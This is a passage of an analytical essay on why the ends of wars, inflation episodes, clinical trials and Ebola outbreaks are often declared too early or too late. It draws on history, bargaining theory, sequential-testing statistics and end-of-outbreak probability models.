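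A count of losses leaves out how many new men a country can call up and how much its people will endure. Soldiers at the front noticed this early. In February 1916 *The Wipers Times*, a British trench newspaper, published a mock calculation that started with 12 million German men of fighting age. After subtracting the dead, the sailors, the obese and the incurably ill, it was left with 16 men on the Western Front.

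In Vietnam the American command tried to measure almost everything. By 1967 it was producing more than six tonnes of reports a day, far more than anyone could absorb. The number of enemy dead became the main measure by default, and political pressure encouraged officers to inflate it. On 21 November 1967 the American commander, General William Westmoreland, told an audience in Washington that the end was beginning to come into view. Ten weeks later communist forces attacked more than a hundred towns and cities in the Tet offensive. They suffered enormous losses, so by the body count the Americans won that battle as well. But the offensive turned many people in Washington against the war.

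Strachan argues that even accurate, rising body counts would have been a poor guide to progress, so false reporting wasn't the main problem. The United States needed North Vietnam to stop fighting, and North Vietnamese deaths mattered only as far as they brought that about. Once officers knew that their superiors judged them by the count, killing became an aim in its own right. He sees the same pattern in Afghanistan, where the coalition measured poppy production and counted dead Taliban leaders.

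Giving up on numbers does little to help, because the claims that replace them are harder to check. The British blockade of Germany in the First World War greatly reduced food imports but had little effect on the army, which was fed first. A. C. Bell, the blockade's official historian, therefore argued that its real effect was on German morale. Advocates of bombing made a similar shift after the Second World War. German industrial output had peaked in the summer of 1944, more than two years into the bombing campaign, so they argued that it would have been higher still without the bombs. They may have been right, but neither their claim nor Bell's can be tested as easily as Callwell's estimate, which had a date by which it could fail.

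The British were right to think that losses would matter, and exhaustion played a large part in Germany's defeat in 1918. But they were wrong to think they could predict the date of that defeat from the rate of German losses.

### An enemy who changes

A planner who treats enemy recruitment as fixed can be wrong by years about when a war will end, even if he knows the enemy's numbers exactly. Suppose a guerrilla force has 100,000 fighters, loses 5,000 a month and recruits 1,000. It shrinks by 4,000 a month and will be gone in 25 months. If the army's methods anger enough people to raise recruitment to 4,000 a month, the force will last 100 months, and at 5,000 it will never shrink, although the monthly body count is the same in all three cases.

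Strachan describes war as reciprocal, with each side's actions changing what the other does. General Martin Dempsey, then head of the US Army's training command, made the same point at the West Point conference whose proceedings Moten edited. He said that when you enter a conflict, "the only certainty is that your presence will change it". The Boers, for example, switched to guerrilla warfare, a change they had decided on before Lord Roberts took Pretoria.

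The aims of a war can also change, which moves the point when it could end. In September 1914 Britain, France and Russia promised one another not to make a separate peace. According to Strachan, this expanded what they were fighting for, and by March 1915 Britain had accepted Russia's claim to Istanbul. Success can also change a side's aims. Micciche notes that from 425 BC Athens rejected several Spartan peace offers although it had already achieved its aims, and it later lost the war.

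War planners predict the end too early when they expect their own side to improve and the enemy to stay the same. Both sides can adapt. Kitchener answered the Boers with blockhouses and camps, which eventually helped to end the war. If planners allowed for changes on both sides, their forecasts would be more uncertain but not necessarily too early.

### How rational enemies can fight a long war

The political scientist James Fearon set out the main rival account in 1995, starting from the fact that war is costly. Suppose that states A and B dispute a territory worth 100, that A would have a 60 per cent chance of winning all of it in a war, and that fighting would cost each side the equivalent of 10. A expects to gain 60 − 10 = 50 by fighting, so it should accept any deal that gives it more than 50. B expects to keep 40 − 10 = 30, so it should be willing to give up anything less than 70. Any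 deal that gives A between 50 and 70 is therefore better for both than war. In general, if A's expected share is *p* and the two sides' costs are *a* and *b*, acceptable deals range from *p* − *a* to *p* + *b*, and this range exists whenever war costs something.

States still fight partly because they have private information. If B believes that A's chance of winning is only 30 per cent, it will offer at most 40, and A will refuse. A could try to prove its strength, but B knows that a weaker state would make the same claims, and A may not want to reveal the plans or weapons that give it its advantage. Battles provide evidence that is harder to fake, so the two sides' estimates should move closer as they fight, until a deal is possible again. How long this takes depends on how much the battles reveal, which neither side can know in advance.

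Also, neither side can guarantee that it will keep its promises. Even if both agree about who is stronger today, B may fear that A will use a truce to rearm and then demand more. It can be rational for B to fight on, even at a disadvantage, if that might stop A from becoming a threat again. Dan Reiter examined this problem in a 2009 book, also called *How Wars End*. One of his cases is Britain, which fought on after France fell in 1940 because its leaders did not believe Hitler would keep an agreement.

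The war in Ukraine seems to fit this part of the theory better than the first. In 2025, as Strachan describes, President Zelensky agreed to a thirty-day ceasefire, while President Putin wanted an immediate settlement that would probably have left Russia in control of Crimea and four other regions. After three years of fighting, each side knew a good deal about the other's strength, so private information doesn't convincingly explain why they didn't settle. Distrust is a more plausible explanation, though their aims may simply have been too far apart.

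Bargaining theory can also account for much of the overconfidence that historians see before wars. Johnson, in *Overconfidence and War*, starts from the same puzzle as Fearon, that rational states should agree about their relative power and avoid fighting. He answers that people have inflated ideas of their own virtue, control and future. But suppose governments overestimate and underestimate their chances equally often. Those that underestimate will tend to make concessions, and the crisis will pass, while those that overestimate will tend to refuse, and some of them will end up at war. A historian who studies only the wars will then find optimists almost everywhere, even though governments in general aren't biased.

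Reasonable forecasts of a war's length can look foolish because people remember the long wars. If wars of a certain kind are equally likely to end in any month they are still being fought, and half are over within six months, one in sixteen will last more than two years. A planner who always predicts six months will be too early half the time, even without any bias.

### Evidence that would separate the two accounts

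The two accounts predict different things about the private forecasts of leaders and their staffs. Public forecasts are less useful for telling the accounts apart because leaders have other reasons to sound confident.

| Evidence to look for | If planners are biased | If they are rational bargainers |
|---|---|---|
| Forecasts in all crises, including those that ended peacefully | Too optimistic on average | Errors in both directions that roughly cancel out |
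| Forecasts by neutral experts with the same information | Less optimistic than the planners' | About the same as the planners' |
| Confidence between the decision and the first battle | Rises without any news | Changes only in response to news |
| Reaction to news from the front | Good news has more effect than bad | Equally reliable news has equal effect |

The best of these tests is probably the comparison with neutral experts, who would have the planners' information but not their commitment to the war. The outside observers of 2022 are only a rough substitute, since they knew less than Moscow about Russia's army and less than Kyiv about Ukraine's. They also expected a quick Russian victory, which suggests that the error didn't depend on having decided to invade and counts against the Rubicon theory as a full explanation. They could have made this error because Ukraine's strength was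 hard to see from outside, or because everyone was judging the armies by what could be counted, such as tanks.

The results may partly support both accounts. A government can lack information about its enemy and also misjudge the information it has. If so, the average error across all crises would show how much of the problem is bias, which is the only part that better methods could remove.

Forecasts also sometimes put the end too late. Before the American-led ground attack on Iraqi forces in and around Kuwait in February 1991, many officials and commentators feared a long campaign with thousands of American deaths. The Iraqi army collapsed within a hundred hours, and fewer than 150 Americans died in battle in the whole war. On 31 October 2001, R. W. Apple asked in the New York Times whether Afghanistan could become another Vietnam. The Taliban abandoned Kabul less than two weeks later,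 which made the question seem foolish, though it seemed much more reasonable after twenty years of war. In August 2021, American officials estimated that Kabul could fall to the Taliban within 90 days, and it fell within the week.

Nobody seems to have counted such errors. They attract less attention than promises of a quick victory, since few people resent a forecaster when a war is shorter than he feared. The 1991 error shows the risk of relying too heavily on the outside view. Pessimists had a precedent in Iraq's eight-year war with Iran, but it was a poor guide to how the same army would do against the United States. By 2003 the precedents suggested a short war. Micciche writes that the recent victory over the Taliban encouraged the United States to expect a war in Iraq of less than five months.

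## Why are endings announced too early, and when too late?

Bias can make planners expect an end too soon, but an unbiased person will also tend to announce the end too early if he does so at the first good sign. Suppose a war is still going on, and a government's careful analysts review the evidence every month. In any one month, there is only a 5 per cent chance that a lull or a misleading report convinces them that the war is over. If the months are independent, the chance of getting through a year without a mistake is 0.95¹², or about 54 per cent, so the chance of at least one mistake is about 46 per cent.

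The risk of declaring victory too early builds up over a year of monthly reviews, even though the analysts are no worse in December than they were in January. This happens because a single encouraging month is enough to prompt a speech declaring victory, while a discouraging month leads only to another review.

When a low monthly count of attacks prompts a government to declare victory, that count will tend to make its progress look better than it is. Suppose attacks average 100 a month, chance alone moves the count between about 80 and 120, and the government declares victory the first time the count falls below 85. The next month's count will probably be back near 100, and newspapers will then report a resurgence even though the underlying rate of attacks has not changed.

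If the analysts wait for two good months in a row before announcing that the war is over, the chance of a false announcement within the year falls from 46 per cent to under 3 per cent, but they announce a real ending at least a month later. This calculation assumes that the months are independent, but if winter stops the fighting, a quiet January is likely to be followed by a quiet February whether or not the war is over.

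### Looking again at the same data

Medical researchers have studied this problem more closely than the people who announce the end of wars. In a trial of a new treatment, they usually call a difference between treated and untreated patients significant if a useless treatment would produce one at least that large less than 5 per cent of the time. If they check the results repeatedly while patients are still joining, each check gives them another chance to mistake a random difference for a real effect.

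These chances overlap because each look includes all the data from earlier looks. With five evenly spaced looks, four-fifths of the data at the last one was already there at the fourth. The results therefore tend to agree, and the risk of error grows more slowly than in the monthly example. Armitage, McPherson and Rowe (1969) studied this risk, including how likely a researcher is to get a significant result at least once in the first 50 tests. *Size of cancer clinical trials and stopping rules* (Pocock, 1978) tabulates the risk for use by people who run trials. The last two columns below give Pocock's figures, and the second column is calculated by simple multiplication.

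| Looks at the 5% level | Risk of a false positive if every look used new data | Risk if each look adds to the same data | Stricter level that keeps the total risk at 5% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 5% | 5% |
| 2 | 10% | 8% | 2.9% |
| 5 | 23% | 14% | 1.6% |
| 10 | 40% | 19% | 1.1% |
| 20 | 64% | 25% | 0.75% |

The risk for five looks is thus about 14 per cent, a figure that *Trial Sequential Analysis in systematic reviews with meta-analysis* (2017) also gives. People sometimes print 23 per cent, which assumes that the looks are independent. That assumption suits comparisons of separate things, such as the twenty genes in *Why, When and How to Adjust Your P Values?*, but not repeated looks at one trial. The main international guideline on reporting trials, in *CONSORT 2025 explanation and elaboration* (Hopewell, Chan and colleagues, 2025), mistakenly puts the risk for five looks at close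 to 19 per cent, which is Pocock's figure for ten. The James Lind Library's *Long overdue recognition of Klim McPherson's 1974 article on sequential analysis* also gives "nearly 20%" for ten.

The risk of a false positive keeps rising with more looks at the data. *Claims, Designs, and Guarantees* (2026) simulated 100 looks at a growing group of school pupils and found a false positive in 37.6 per cent of runs, very close to the 37 per cent in Pocock's table. With unlimited looks the risk reaches 100 per cent, so a researcher who keeps looking will eventually find a significant effect of a useless treatment. Pocock also surveyed the organisers of 40 cancer trials. Of these, 33 had examined their results during the trial, and 22 of the 38 who described their stopping policy had no rule.

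Evidence about a war falls somewhere between the two columns, because a monthly count of attacks is mostly new information, whereas a map of who controls which towns carries over from month to month. Nobody seems to have measured how often analysts are wrong at each review, but if it were only 5 per cent of the time, a year of monthly reviews would produce a false ending somewhere between about 20 and 46 per cent of the time.

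### Trials that stopped early because the treatment seemed to work

Researchers sometimes stop a trial early because the interim results look so good that it seems wrong to keep giving other patients a placebo. Briel, Lane and colleagues explain in *Stopping randomized trials early for benefit* (2009) that this decision may come at a "random high" in the treatment's apparent effect. Montori and colleagues had reviewed 143 of these trials in *Randomized trials stopped early for benefit* (2005). Half of them had stopped after 66 or fewer patients had suffered the event the treatment was supposed to prevent, such as a death or a stroke. The published reports of 94 per cent of the trials left out at least one important detail, such as the planned size of the trial or whether a stopping rule had informed the decision.

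*Stopping Randomized Trials Early for Benefit and Estimation of Treatment Effects* (Bassler, Briel and colleagues, 2010), known as STOPIT-2, measured how much trials that stop early exaggerate a treatment's benefit. It compared 91 trials that had stopped early with 424 matching trials that had not, covering 63 medical questions. On average, the relative risk, which is the risk of the event with the treatment divided by the risk without it, was 0.71 times as high in the trials that stopped early as in the matching trials. If the completed trials found that a drug cut the risk by 20 per cent, the ones that stopped early would typically report a cut of about 43 per cent. For 39 of the 63 questions, the completed trials taken together showed no significant benefit.

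Several statisticians objected in letters to the journal. Scott Berry, Bradley Carlin and Jason Connor compared the method to sorting patients into groups after seeing how well they had done. A trial stops early only if its results are very good, so trials that stop early are bound to look better than the rest. Steven Goodman, Donald Berry and Janet Wittes added that the bias is negligible when averaged over all trials, and that leaving out the trials that stopped early would create a bias in the other direction. Bassler and colleagues had run a second comparison that included those trials, and the ratio was 0.85, still an exaggeration but about half as large as in the first comparison.

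The two sides were mostly answering different questions. Goodman and his co-authors are right about the average of all trials, which a careful reviewer will eventually see. But a doctor who reads about one trial in the news because it stopped early sees only a selected result. The public is in the same position when a leader announces that a war is won, because leaders rarely hold press conferences in months when the data are disappointing.

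A simulation avoids the dispute about which trials to compare, because the researchers set the true benefit themselves. Liu and Garrison (2022), in *Overestimation of benefit when clinical trials stop early*, simulated a million trials, each with one interim look and a strict threshold for stopping. About 47,000 stopped early, and in these the typical true reduction in risk was about two-thirds of the observed reduction, with a median overestimate of 14.9 percentage points. When the same kind of trial ran to its planned end, significant results overestimated the benefit by 5.3 points. In very large trials that stopped early, the overestimate was only 2.3 points. The number of events mattered most. Liu and Garrison recommend waiting for at least 250 events, while Bassler and colleagues found large exaggeration in real trials with fewer than 500.

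The treatment was harmful in under 1 per cent of the simulated trials that stopped. Stopping a trial when its results look good seldom gets the direction of the effect wrong, but it often gets the size wrong. Many announcements of victory have the same fault. When President Trump said in March 2026 that the war with Iran was won, Iran's forces had become much weaker, but not weak enough for the war to end.

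#### What a rule set in advance can and can't do

Statisticians can correct for repeated looks at the data by deciding before the trial how much evidence each look will need. One version, which DeMets and Lan (1994) say in *Interim Analysis* has gained considerable appeal, sets a very high threshold for the first look and lowers it for each later one. They measure a result by its distance from "no effect" in units of chance variation. A trial with a single look needs 1.96 units. With five planned looks, the thresholds are about 4.56, 3.23, 2.63, 2.28 and 2.04, which together keep the total risk of a false positive at 5 per cent.

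An American trial of the drug propranolol in 3,837 heart attack patients used a rule of this kind with seven planned looks. At the fifth look, the result fell just short of the threshold, and the trial continued. At the sixth, it reached 2.82 against a threshold of 2.23. The monitoring board still debated whether to stop, because stopping would leave unclear whether the drug helped for five years or only three. It decided that patients and doctors had to know, and the trial ended almost a year early. An early announcement can therefore be sound. Susan Ellenberg, David DeMets and Thomas Fleming argued in reply to STOPIT-2 that continuing to withhold a life-saving treatment just to measure its benefit more exactly would raise serious ethical concerns.

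Such a rule limits how often researchers announce a benefit that doesn't exist, but it does much less to stop them exaggerating a real one. Bassler and colleagues found that having a formal rule made no significant difference to the gap once they accounted for the number of events. In the simulation, even a far stricter threshold left a typical overestimate of 11 points. Ellenberg and her co-authors reply that researchers can correct the estimate afterwards with standard methods, but concede that few do so as often as they should.

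### When inflation falls and then sticks

Inflation is closer to war than trials are, because the problem changes and governments react to it, whereas the truth that a trial measures stays fixed. *One Hundred Inflation Shocks* (Ari, Mulas-Granados and colleagues, 2026), a study by economists mostly at the International Monetary Fund, identified 111 episodes in 56 countries between 1973 and 2014 in which inflation rose by at least two percentage points within a year. It counted an episode as resolved if inflation was back within one point of its old rate five years later. That happened in 64 of the 111 episodes and took more than three years on average.

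In 42 of the 47 unresolved episodes, inflation fell at first, then either stuck at a high level or rose again. Ari and colleagues call these "premature celebrations", but they looked only at the path of inflation and did not check whether any minister or central banker had celebrated. Their threshold for an initial fall was low. Inflation had to drop by only one percentage point or a tenth of the original jump within three years. Doubling the threshold didn't change the result much.

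The nine-in-ten figure covers only the 47 episodes already known to have ended badly, so it is not the share of all early falls in inflation that fail to last. Most or all of the 64 resolved episodes must also have had an early fall. If all of them did, 42 of 106 early falls, or 40 per cent, failed to last, and if some did not, the share is higher. The 40 per cent figure is more useful to someone who sees inflation drop and wants to know whether the problem is over.

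Endings are announced too early partly because a total can fall sharply while the lasting part of the problem stays the same. Suppose inflation was 3 per cent before an oil shock. In the year of the shock, other prices and wages start rising by 6 per cent and dearer oil adds 5 points, making 11. The next year oil stays expensive but its price stops rising, so inflation drops to 6 per cent. The headline rate has nearly halved, but other prices and wages are still rising by 6 per cent. The defeat of a regular army can mislead in the same way, as it did in Iraq in 2003. The most visible part of the enemy disappears and total violence falls sharply, but the part that will persist is still there.

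The other explanation is that governments relax when they see inflation fall. In countries that resolved inflation after the oil shocks of the 1970s, inflation-adjusted short-term interest rates rose by about one percentage point on average from their level before the shock. In countries that failed, they fell by 4.5 points. The successful countries also kept their policies steadier. Ari and colleagues present these as associations, and part of the gap in rates is automatic because high inflation itself lowers the adjusted rate. But if relaxing too soon does bring inflation back, then believing it is beaten helps it return, much as Britain's recall of generals from South Africa in 1900 encouraged the Boers.

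### Reasons to speak early

So far the announcer has been honest and has wanted only to be right, but real announcers also care about what happens to them. Let *p* be the probability that the war is over, *E* the harm to a leader from announcing an end that turns out to be false, and *L* the harm to him from keeping quiet about a real one. His expected harm is (1 − *p*)*E* if he speaks and *pL* if he stays silent, so he does better to speak when *p* is greater than *E*/(*E* + *L*). If both mistakes would harm him equally, he will speak once he is more than 50 per cent sure. If keeping quiet about a real end would harm him nine times as much as a false announcement, he will speak at anything over 10 per cent, and if a false announcement would harm him nine times as much, he will wait for 90 per cent. Two leaders who read the same evidence honestly can therefore announce the end years apart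 because they face different consequences for being wrong.

Medical researchers face a mild form of the pressure to declare success early. Bassler and colleagues found that 68 per cent of trials stopped early appeared in leading journals, compared with 30 per cent of matching trials that were not. Briel and colleagues cite a review of recent cancer trials in which companies had used almost 80 per cent of those stopped early to seek regulatory approval. An early success may also make correction less likely. Prutsky, Domecq and colleagues (2013), in *Initiation and continuation of randomized trials after the publication of a trial*, tested whether it has a "freezing effect", leading other researchers to drop trials that might have shown a smaller benefit.

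#### Elections

Elections encourage governments to announce victory early, because a victory after the vote can't help them win it. In September 1900, with Lord Roberts's army in Pretoria, the British government called a general election and campaigned on its conduct of the war in South Africa. It won a majority of more than 130 seats, but the war went on for another nineteen months. Ministers may well have believed that the war was nearly over, since Roberts had told them that the Boer leaders thought further resistance hopeless, and an election gives a government less reason to question such news.

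On 26 October 1972, twelve days before the American presidential election, Henry Kissinger, President Nixon's national security adviser, told reporters that "peace is at hand" in Vietnam. South Vietnam's president had not accepted the draft terms. The talks broke down in December, the United States bombed Hanoi heavily, and the parties did not sign an agreement until late January. North Vietnam had published the draft terms on the day Kissinger spoke, and he had to respond, so the election is not the only possible explanation for his timing. Nixon was also so far ahead in the polls that he hardly needed the help.

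#### Troop withdrawals and Senator Aiken's advice

A government that wants to bring its troops home has a reason to say that they have finished the job. On 19 December 2018 President Trump announced the withdrawal of about 2,000 American troops from Syria and wrote, "We have defeated ISIS in Syria, my only reason for being there". The Islamic State (ISIS) still held territory there. In cases like this, the government seems to decide to leave first and then claim victory because that makes the decision easier to defend.

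People who openly recommend claiming victory as a way to leave a war often quote George Aiken, a Republican senator from Vermont, as saying that the United States should "declare victory and get out" of Vietnam. His actual proposal, in a Senate speech on 19 October 1966, was more cautious. He suggested declaring that "this stage of the Vietnam war is over". He argued that the United States had won in the sense that its forces controlled most of the field and no enemy was in a position to take over South Vietnam. He wanted the troops to regroup gradually around strategic centres, rather than all come home at once, and to replace bombing with reconnaissance. He expected the struggle to become mainly political.

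Aiken's proposal combined a decision to leave with a claim of victory, and the claim was at least arguable. North Vietnam could not have taken over the South in 1966, but that was because more than 300,000 American troops were in the way. The claim would have failed as a forecast of what would happen after they left, as Saigon's fall in April 1975 showed. Yet about 50,000 of the 58,000 Americans who died in the war died after he spoke, and South Vietnam fell anyway. Nobody can know how the war would have gone if President Johnson had taken the advice. But if the outcome had been the same, a declaration that later looked foolish would have done far less harm than six more years of American fighting.

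### Reasons to speak late, or never

Declaring an end also takes things away from people, most clearly emergency powers. In December 1950 President Truman proclaimed a national emergency because of the Korean War. It stayed in force until September 1978, 25 years after the armistice. A Senate committee reported in 1973 that four such emergencies were still open, the oldest from 1933, and that together they gave presidents the use of about 470 special provisions of law. In 1976 Congress responded by passing an act that ends an emergency after a year unless the president renews it. Presidents have renewed them, and the emergency that President Carter declared over Iran in November 1979 was still in force in 2025.

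A government can announce the end of a war too early in a speech and too late in law, as the United States did in Iraq. President Bush declared major combat over in May 2003, but the last troops of the original campaign left in 2011. Congress repealed the 2002 law authorising the war only in December 2025. The same act repealed the authorisation for the Gulf War, which had ended almost 35 years before. While the 2002 law was still in force, the Trump administration cited it as part of the legal basis for killing an Iranian general, Qassem Soleimani, in January 2020, although Congress had passed it for a different purpose.

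Budgets work in a similar way. From 2011 an American law capped defence spending, but money for overseas operations didn't count towards the cap. The Pentagon and Congress therefore had good reason to keep the war account open and pay for ordinary needs from it. In 2018 the Congressional Budget Office estimated that an average of more than $50 billion a year from that account had gone to lasting activities rather than the temporary costs of war.

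Fear of blame may also lead officials to announce endings too late. An official who ends a war or lifts a precaution will be held responsible if the danger returns, while one who keeps it going a year too long will rarely be criticized. In the formula, *E* is large and *L* is small. After Obama withdrew from Iraq in 2011, critics blamed him for the rise of the Islamic State there three years later. Biden's average approval rating dropped below 50 per cent in August 2021, the month Kabul fell, and never recovered, although the pandemic and rising prices also hurt him. Any later president will have noticed both cases, though neither proves that fear of blame prolongs wars.

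#### The war on terror

All of these reasons apply to the war on terror, which also began with a goal that nobody could ever confirm had been met. On 20 September 2001, President Bush told Congress that the war would not end "until every terrorist group of global reach has been found, stopped and defeated". A new group can form at any time, so by this criterion any announcement that the war was over would, strictly speaking, be premature.

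After interviewing about sixty experts, the journalist James Fallows argued in *Declaring Victory*, published in the Atlantic in September 2006, that the United States was succeeding in the war on terror and should declare it over. Al-Qaeda had lost its base in Afghanistan and many of its leaders, and its survivors found it hard to communicate and move money. Fallows accepted that terrorists would attack again, but he thought they could now do damage on the scale of 2001 only by provoking the United States into overreacting, which a permanent state of war made more likely. Police and intelligence work against terrorists would continue after the declaration.

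One objection is that the next bomb would have made a president who took this advice look foolish. Fallows had partly answered it by choosing a criterion that a single bomb would not violate, and by that criterion his claim has held up well. As of 2025, the deadliest jihadist attack in the United States since he wrote was the 2016 shooting at an Orlando nightclub, which killed 49 people, compared with almost 3,000 deaths on 11 September 2001. It is harder to know whether the claim would have held if the government had acted on it, because the United States kept hunting al-Qaeda's leaders throughout that time. The Islamic State's conquests in 2014 would also have put pressure on any president to stop calling the war finished.

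Officials later came close to adopting a criterion of this kind. In November 2012 Jeh Johnson, the Pentagon's chief lawyer, said in Oxford that there would be a "tipping point" at which al-Qaeda could no longer attempt a strategic attack on the United States. After that, he said, the police and intelligence services would handle the fight, with the armed forces in reserve. No president has announced that this point has been reached. On 21 September 2021 Biden told the United Nations that, for the first time in twenty years, the United States was not at war. American forces had carried out a strike on an al-Qaeda leader in Syria the day before. The 2001 law that authorised force against those behind the September 11 attacks has no expiry date, and Congress left it in place when it repealed the two Iraq authorisations in 2025.

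## How do health authorities decide when an epidemic is over?

Unlike victory in the war on terror, the end of an Ebola outbreak has an official definition that anyone can check by counting days. Ebola is a virus that spreads through the body fluids of people who are ill or have died, and it kills 25% to 90% of patients, depending on the outbreak. When Nigeria's outbreak ended in October 2014, the World Health Organization (WHO, 2014) explained that a country can declare the end once 42 days have passed without a new case. This is twice the longest incubation period (the time from infection to first symptoms), which WHO puts at 21 days.

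The count starts when the last known patient tests negative for the second time or, if the patient died, after a safe burial. Anyone that patient infected should fall ill within 21 days. The count runs for another 21 days as a margin for error, which gives investigators who miss one generation of cases a chance to find the next.

*A Quantitative Framework for Defining the End of an Infectious Disease Outbreak* (Djaafara, Imai and colleagues, 2020) shows that rules for other diseases vary considerably. Authorities waited six months without a case of yellow fever in Angola and Congo, but seven weeks for cholera in South Sudan. In Nigeria, they required only that meningitis cases stay below the level that counts as an epidemic for eight weeks.

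### Liberia's four declarations

Liberia met the 42-day rule three times before its epidemic was over. At the peak, in August and September 2014, the country reported 300 to 400 new cases a week. WHO's *The Ebola outbreak in Liberia is over* (2015) announced the end on 9 May 2015, 42 days after the burial of the last confirmed patient. The disease reappeared on 29 June and infected six people, according to fitfortravel's *Ebola Virus Transmission in Liberia (Declared Over)* (2015), a notice from Scotland's health service.

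WHO declared Liberia free of transmission again on 3 September. In November a boy from a suburb of the capital, Monrovia, fell ill (Africanews, 2016). WHO made a third declaration on 14 January 2016, and on 1 April a woman died of Ebola near Monrovia. She had caught it in neighbouring Guinea and infected her two children, according to Reuters' *WHO declares Liberia free of active Ebola virus transmission* (2016). WHO made its fourth declaration on 9 June, in *End of the most recent Ebola virus disease outbreak in Liberia* (2016), and the epidemic did not come back.

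All three failed declarations correctly reported 42 days without a case, but they were wrong, or at least misleading, because people took this to mean that the virus had gone. The third is the easiest to defend, since a case from Guinea doesn't show that anyone in Liberia was still spreading the disease in January. WHO had also become more careful by then. In *Latest Ebola outbreak over in Liberia* (2016), WHO announced that all known chains of transmission in West Africa had stopped, but added that it expected more flare-ups. The next day it confirmed a new case in Sierra Leone, as HCPLive (2016) noted in an update, which was consistent with WHO's forecast but contradicted any headline that Ebola was over.

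The rule failed in Liberia mainly because it is based on the incubation period, and the virus can outlast that period in people who have recovered. It can survive for months in parts of the body that the immune system reaches poorly, such as the testes, and then spread through sex. Investigators concluded that the boy's mother had probably carried the virus since 2014. The woman caught it in a cluster in Guinea that began with a man who still had the virus in his semen more than 500 days after his illness. In 2021 Guinea had another outbreak, and the virus was so similar to the earlier strain that it had probably persisted in a survivor for about five years, longer than any practical waiting period.

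### What 42 silent days can show

The rule can also fail if investigators miss cases. Suppose there is a 50 per cent chance that transmission is continuing undetected when the last known patient recovers. If it is, a new generation of cases appears every 21 days, and investigators have an 80 per cent chance of detecting each generation. The probability that they miss two in a row is 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.04. If transmission has stopped, they are certain to find no cases for 42 days. Since the two possibilities were equally likely at the start, Bayes' rule gives a probability of 0.04/(0.04 + 1), or 3.8 per cent, that transmission is continuing after 42 days without a detected case.

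If investigators have only a 40 per cent chance of detecting each generation, they have a 36 per cent chance of missing two in a row (0.6 × 0.6). The remaining risk after 42 days is then 0.36/1.36, or 26 per cent.

| Days without a detected case | Risk that transmission continues, 80% detection | Risk that transmission continues, 40% detection |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 50% |
| 21 | 17% | 38% |
| 42 | 3.8% | 26% |
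| 63 | 0.8% | 18% |
| 84 | 0.2% | 11% |
| 126 | under 0.01% | 4.5% |

The same 42 days can therefore be much stronger evidence in a district with good surveillance than in one without it. The initial chance of hidden transmission matters too. If it was only one in ten, 40 per cent detection also leaves a risk of 3.8 per cent.

The calculation assumes that investigators who miss one generation of cases are no more likely to miss the next. But a village that hides its sick from health workers in May will probably still do so in June. If a chain of transmission that escapes detection once always escapes again, the second 21 days add no information, and the risk stays at 17 per cent even with 80 per cent detection.

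### From a rule to a probability

Hidden transmission may also die out by itself, which the simple example leaves out. Epidemiologists have built fuller models that allow for this and estimate the end-of-outbreak probability, which is the probability that no further cases will occur, given the data so far.

*Exact calculation of end-of-outbreak probabilities using contact tracing data* (Bradbury, Hart and colleagues, 2023) uses four inputs. Two are records of when each known patient fell ill and who infected whom. The other two are probability distributions, one for how many people a patient infects and one for the serial interval, the time between a patient's first symptoms and those of someone the patient infected. The paper combines all four in a branching process, a model in which each patient infects a random number of others, who fall ill after random delays and infect others in turn.

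For a patient who fell ill *t* days ago and has infected *a* people so far, the probability of causing no more cases is

[1 − *q*(1 − *F*(*t*))]^(*k* + *a*), where *q* = *R*/(*R* + *k*).

Here *R* is the average number of people a patient infects, and *F*(*t*) is the share of serial intervals that last *t* days or less. The parameter *k* describes how evenly patients spread the disease. When *k* is low, a few patients cause most of the infections. Multiplying the results for all known patients gives the end-of-outbreak probability.

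Bradbury and colleagues applied the formula to an outbreak of eight cases in 2017 in Likati, a health zone in the north of the Democratic Republic of the Congo. They took *R* as 0.95 and *k* as 0.18, which means that about 72 per cent of patients infect nobody. By 17 April, 21 days had passed since the only case so far. About 23 per cent of serial intervals are longer than 21 days, and *q* is 0.84, so the formula gave a probability of (1 − 0.84 × 0.23)^0.18, or 0.96, that the outbreak was over. Then six more people fell ill, and by 2 May the probability had fallen to 0.004.

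An event with a 4 per cent chance should happen about once in 25 times, so this doesn't prove the model wrong. Bradbury and colleagues found the same pattern in an outbreak of Nipah virus in Bangladesh, where the estimate just before the second case was 0.98. But outbreaks that stop at one patient rarely become case studies, so their sample was bound to favour outbreaks where another case appeared. They suggest that their values for *R* and *k* may also have been wrong for these outbreaks. The most practical objection is that the model treats an absence of reported cases as an absence of cases, but nobody was looking for cases in April because the authorities didn't identify the Likati outbreak until May.

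### Is 42 days too short or too long?

Djaafara and colleagues concluded that a 42-day wait is too short before declaring an Ebola outbreak over. They simulated outbreaks with features of the West African epidemic, varying how easily the virus spread, how many cases went unreported and whether earlier patients could still infect others. In most scenarios, the probability that the outbreak was over after 42 days was below 46 per cent. They recommend a preliminary declaration 63 days after the last known patient's first symptoms, then 90 days of close surveillance before the official end.

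Hart, Buckingham and colleagues (2024) reached nearly the opposite conclusion in *Optimizing the timing of an end-of-outbreak declaration*. They extended the Bradbury method to outbreaks where nobody knows who infected whom by averaging over many chains of infection that fit the dates. When the authorities declared the Likati outbreak over, the remaining risk of another case was 0.12 per cent. For a larger outbreak of 130 cases in Congo's Équateur province in 2020, it was 0.01 per cent. If the authorities had accepted a risk of 1 per cent, they could have declared the end 12 days earlier in Likati and 23 days earlier in Équateur.

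The two proposals are closer than they appear from the percentages. In West Africa, patients died an average of about eight days after their first symptoms or recovered after about 15. The present rule therefore usually means waiting 50 to 57 days from the first symptoms, so a 63-day rule would add one or two weeks. Hart and colleagues would have stopped waiting after 40 days in Likati and 44 in Équateur.

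Much of the disagreement comes from what each team assumed about the virus and the surveillance. Hart and colleagues assumed that a few patients cause most infections, so most hidden chains of infection would soon die out, and that every case was reported. In several of their simulations, Djaafara and colleagues assumed that patients differed much less in how many people they infected and that some cases were missed. They also counted infections that nobody would ever report. Hart and colleagues had the advantage of using real outbreaks, but two outbreaks with intensive contact tracing are a poor guide to places where health workers miss many cases.

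Djaafara and colleagues support their case with real flare-ups in West Africa, which came 51, 68, 78 and 80 days after declarations. Waiting an extra week or two would not have caught any of them. All four fell within the 90 days of surveillance, so they support the two-step declaration more strongly than the change from 42 to 63 days. Neither model includes survivors who carry the virus for months.

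#### Counting the cases that nobody reported

Two papers accounted for unreported cases in the calculation for a third Congolese outbreak, in Équateur in 2018. The outbreak had 54 recorded cases, and an international response team left on 24 July, when the authorities declared it over. In *Real-time inference of the end of an outbreak*, Ogi-Gittins, Polonsky and colleagues (2025) generated many possible sets of true weekly case numbers consistent with the reported ones, and averaged the risk over them. In *Estimation of end-of-outbreak probabilities*, Plank, Hart and colleagues (2025) also allowed for delays between infection and reporting.

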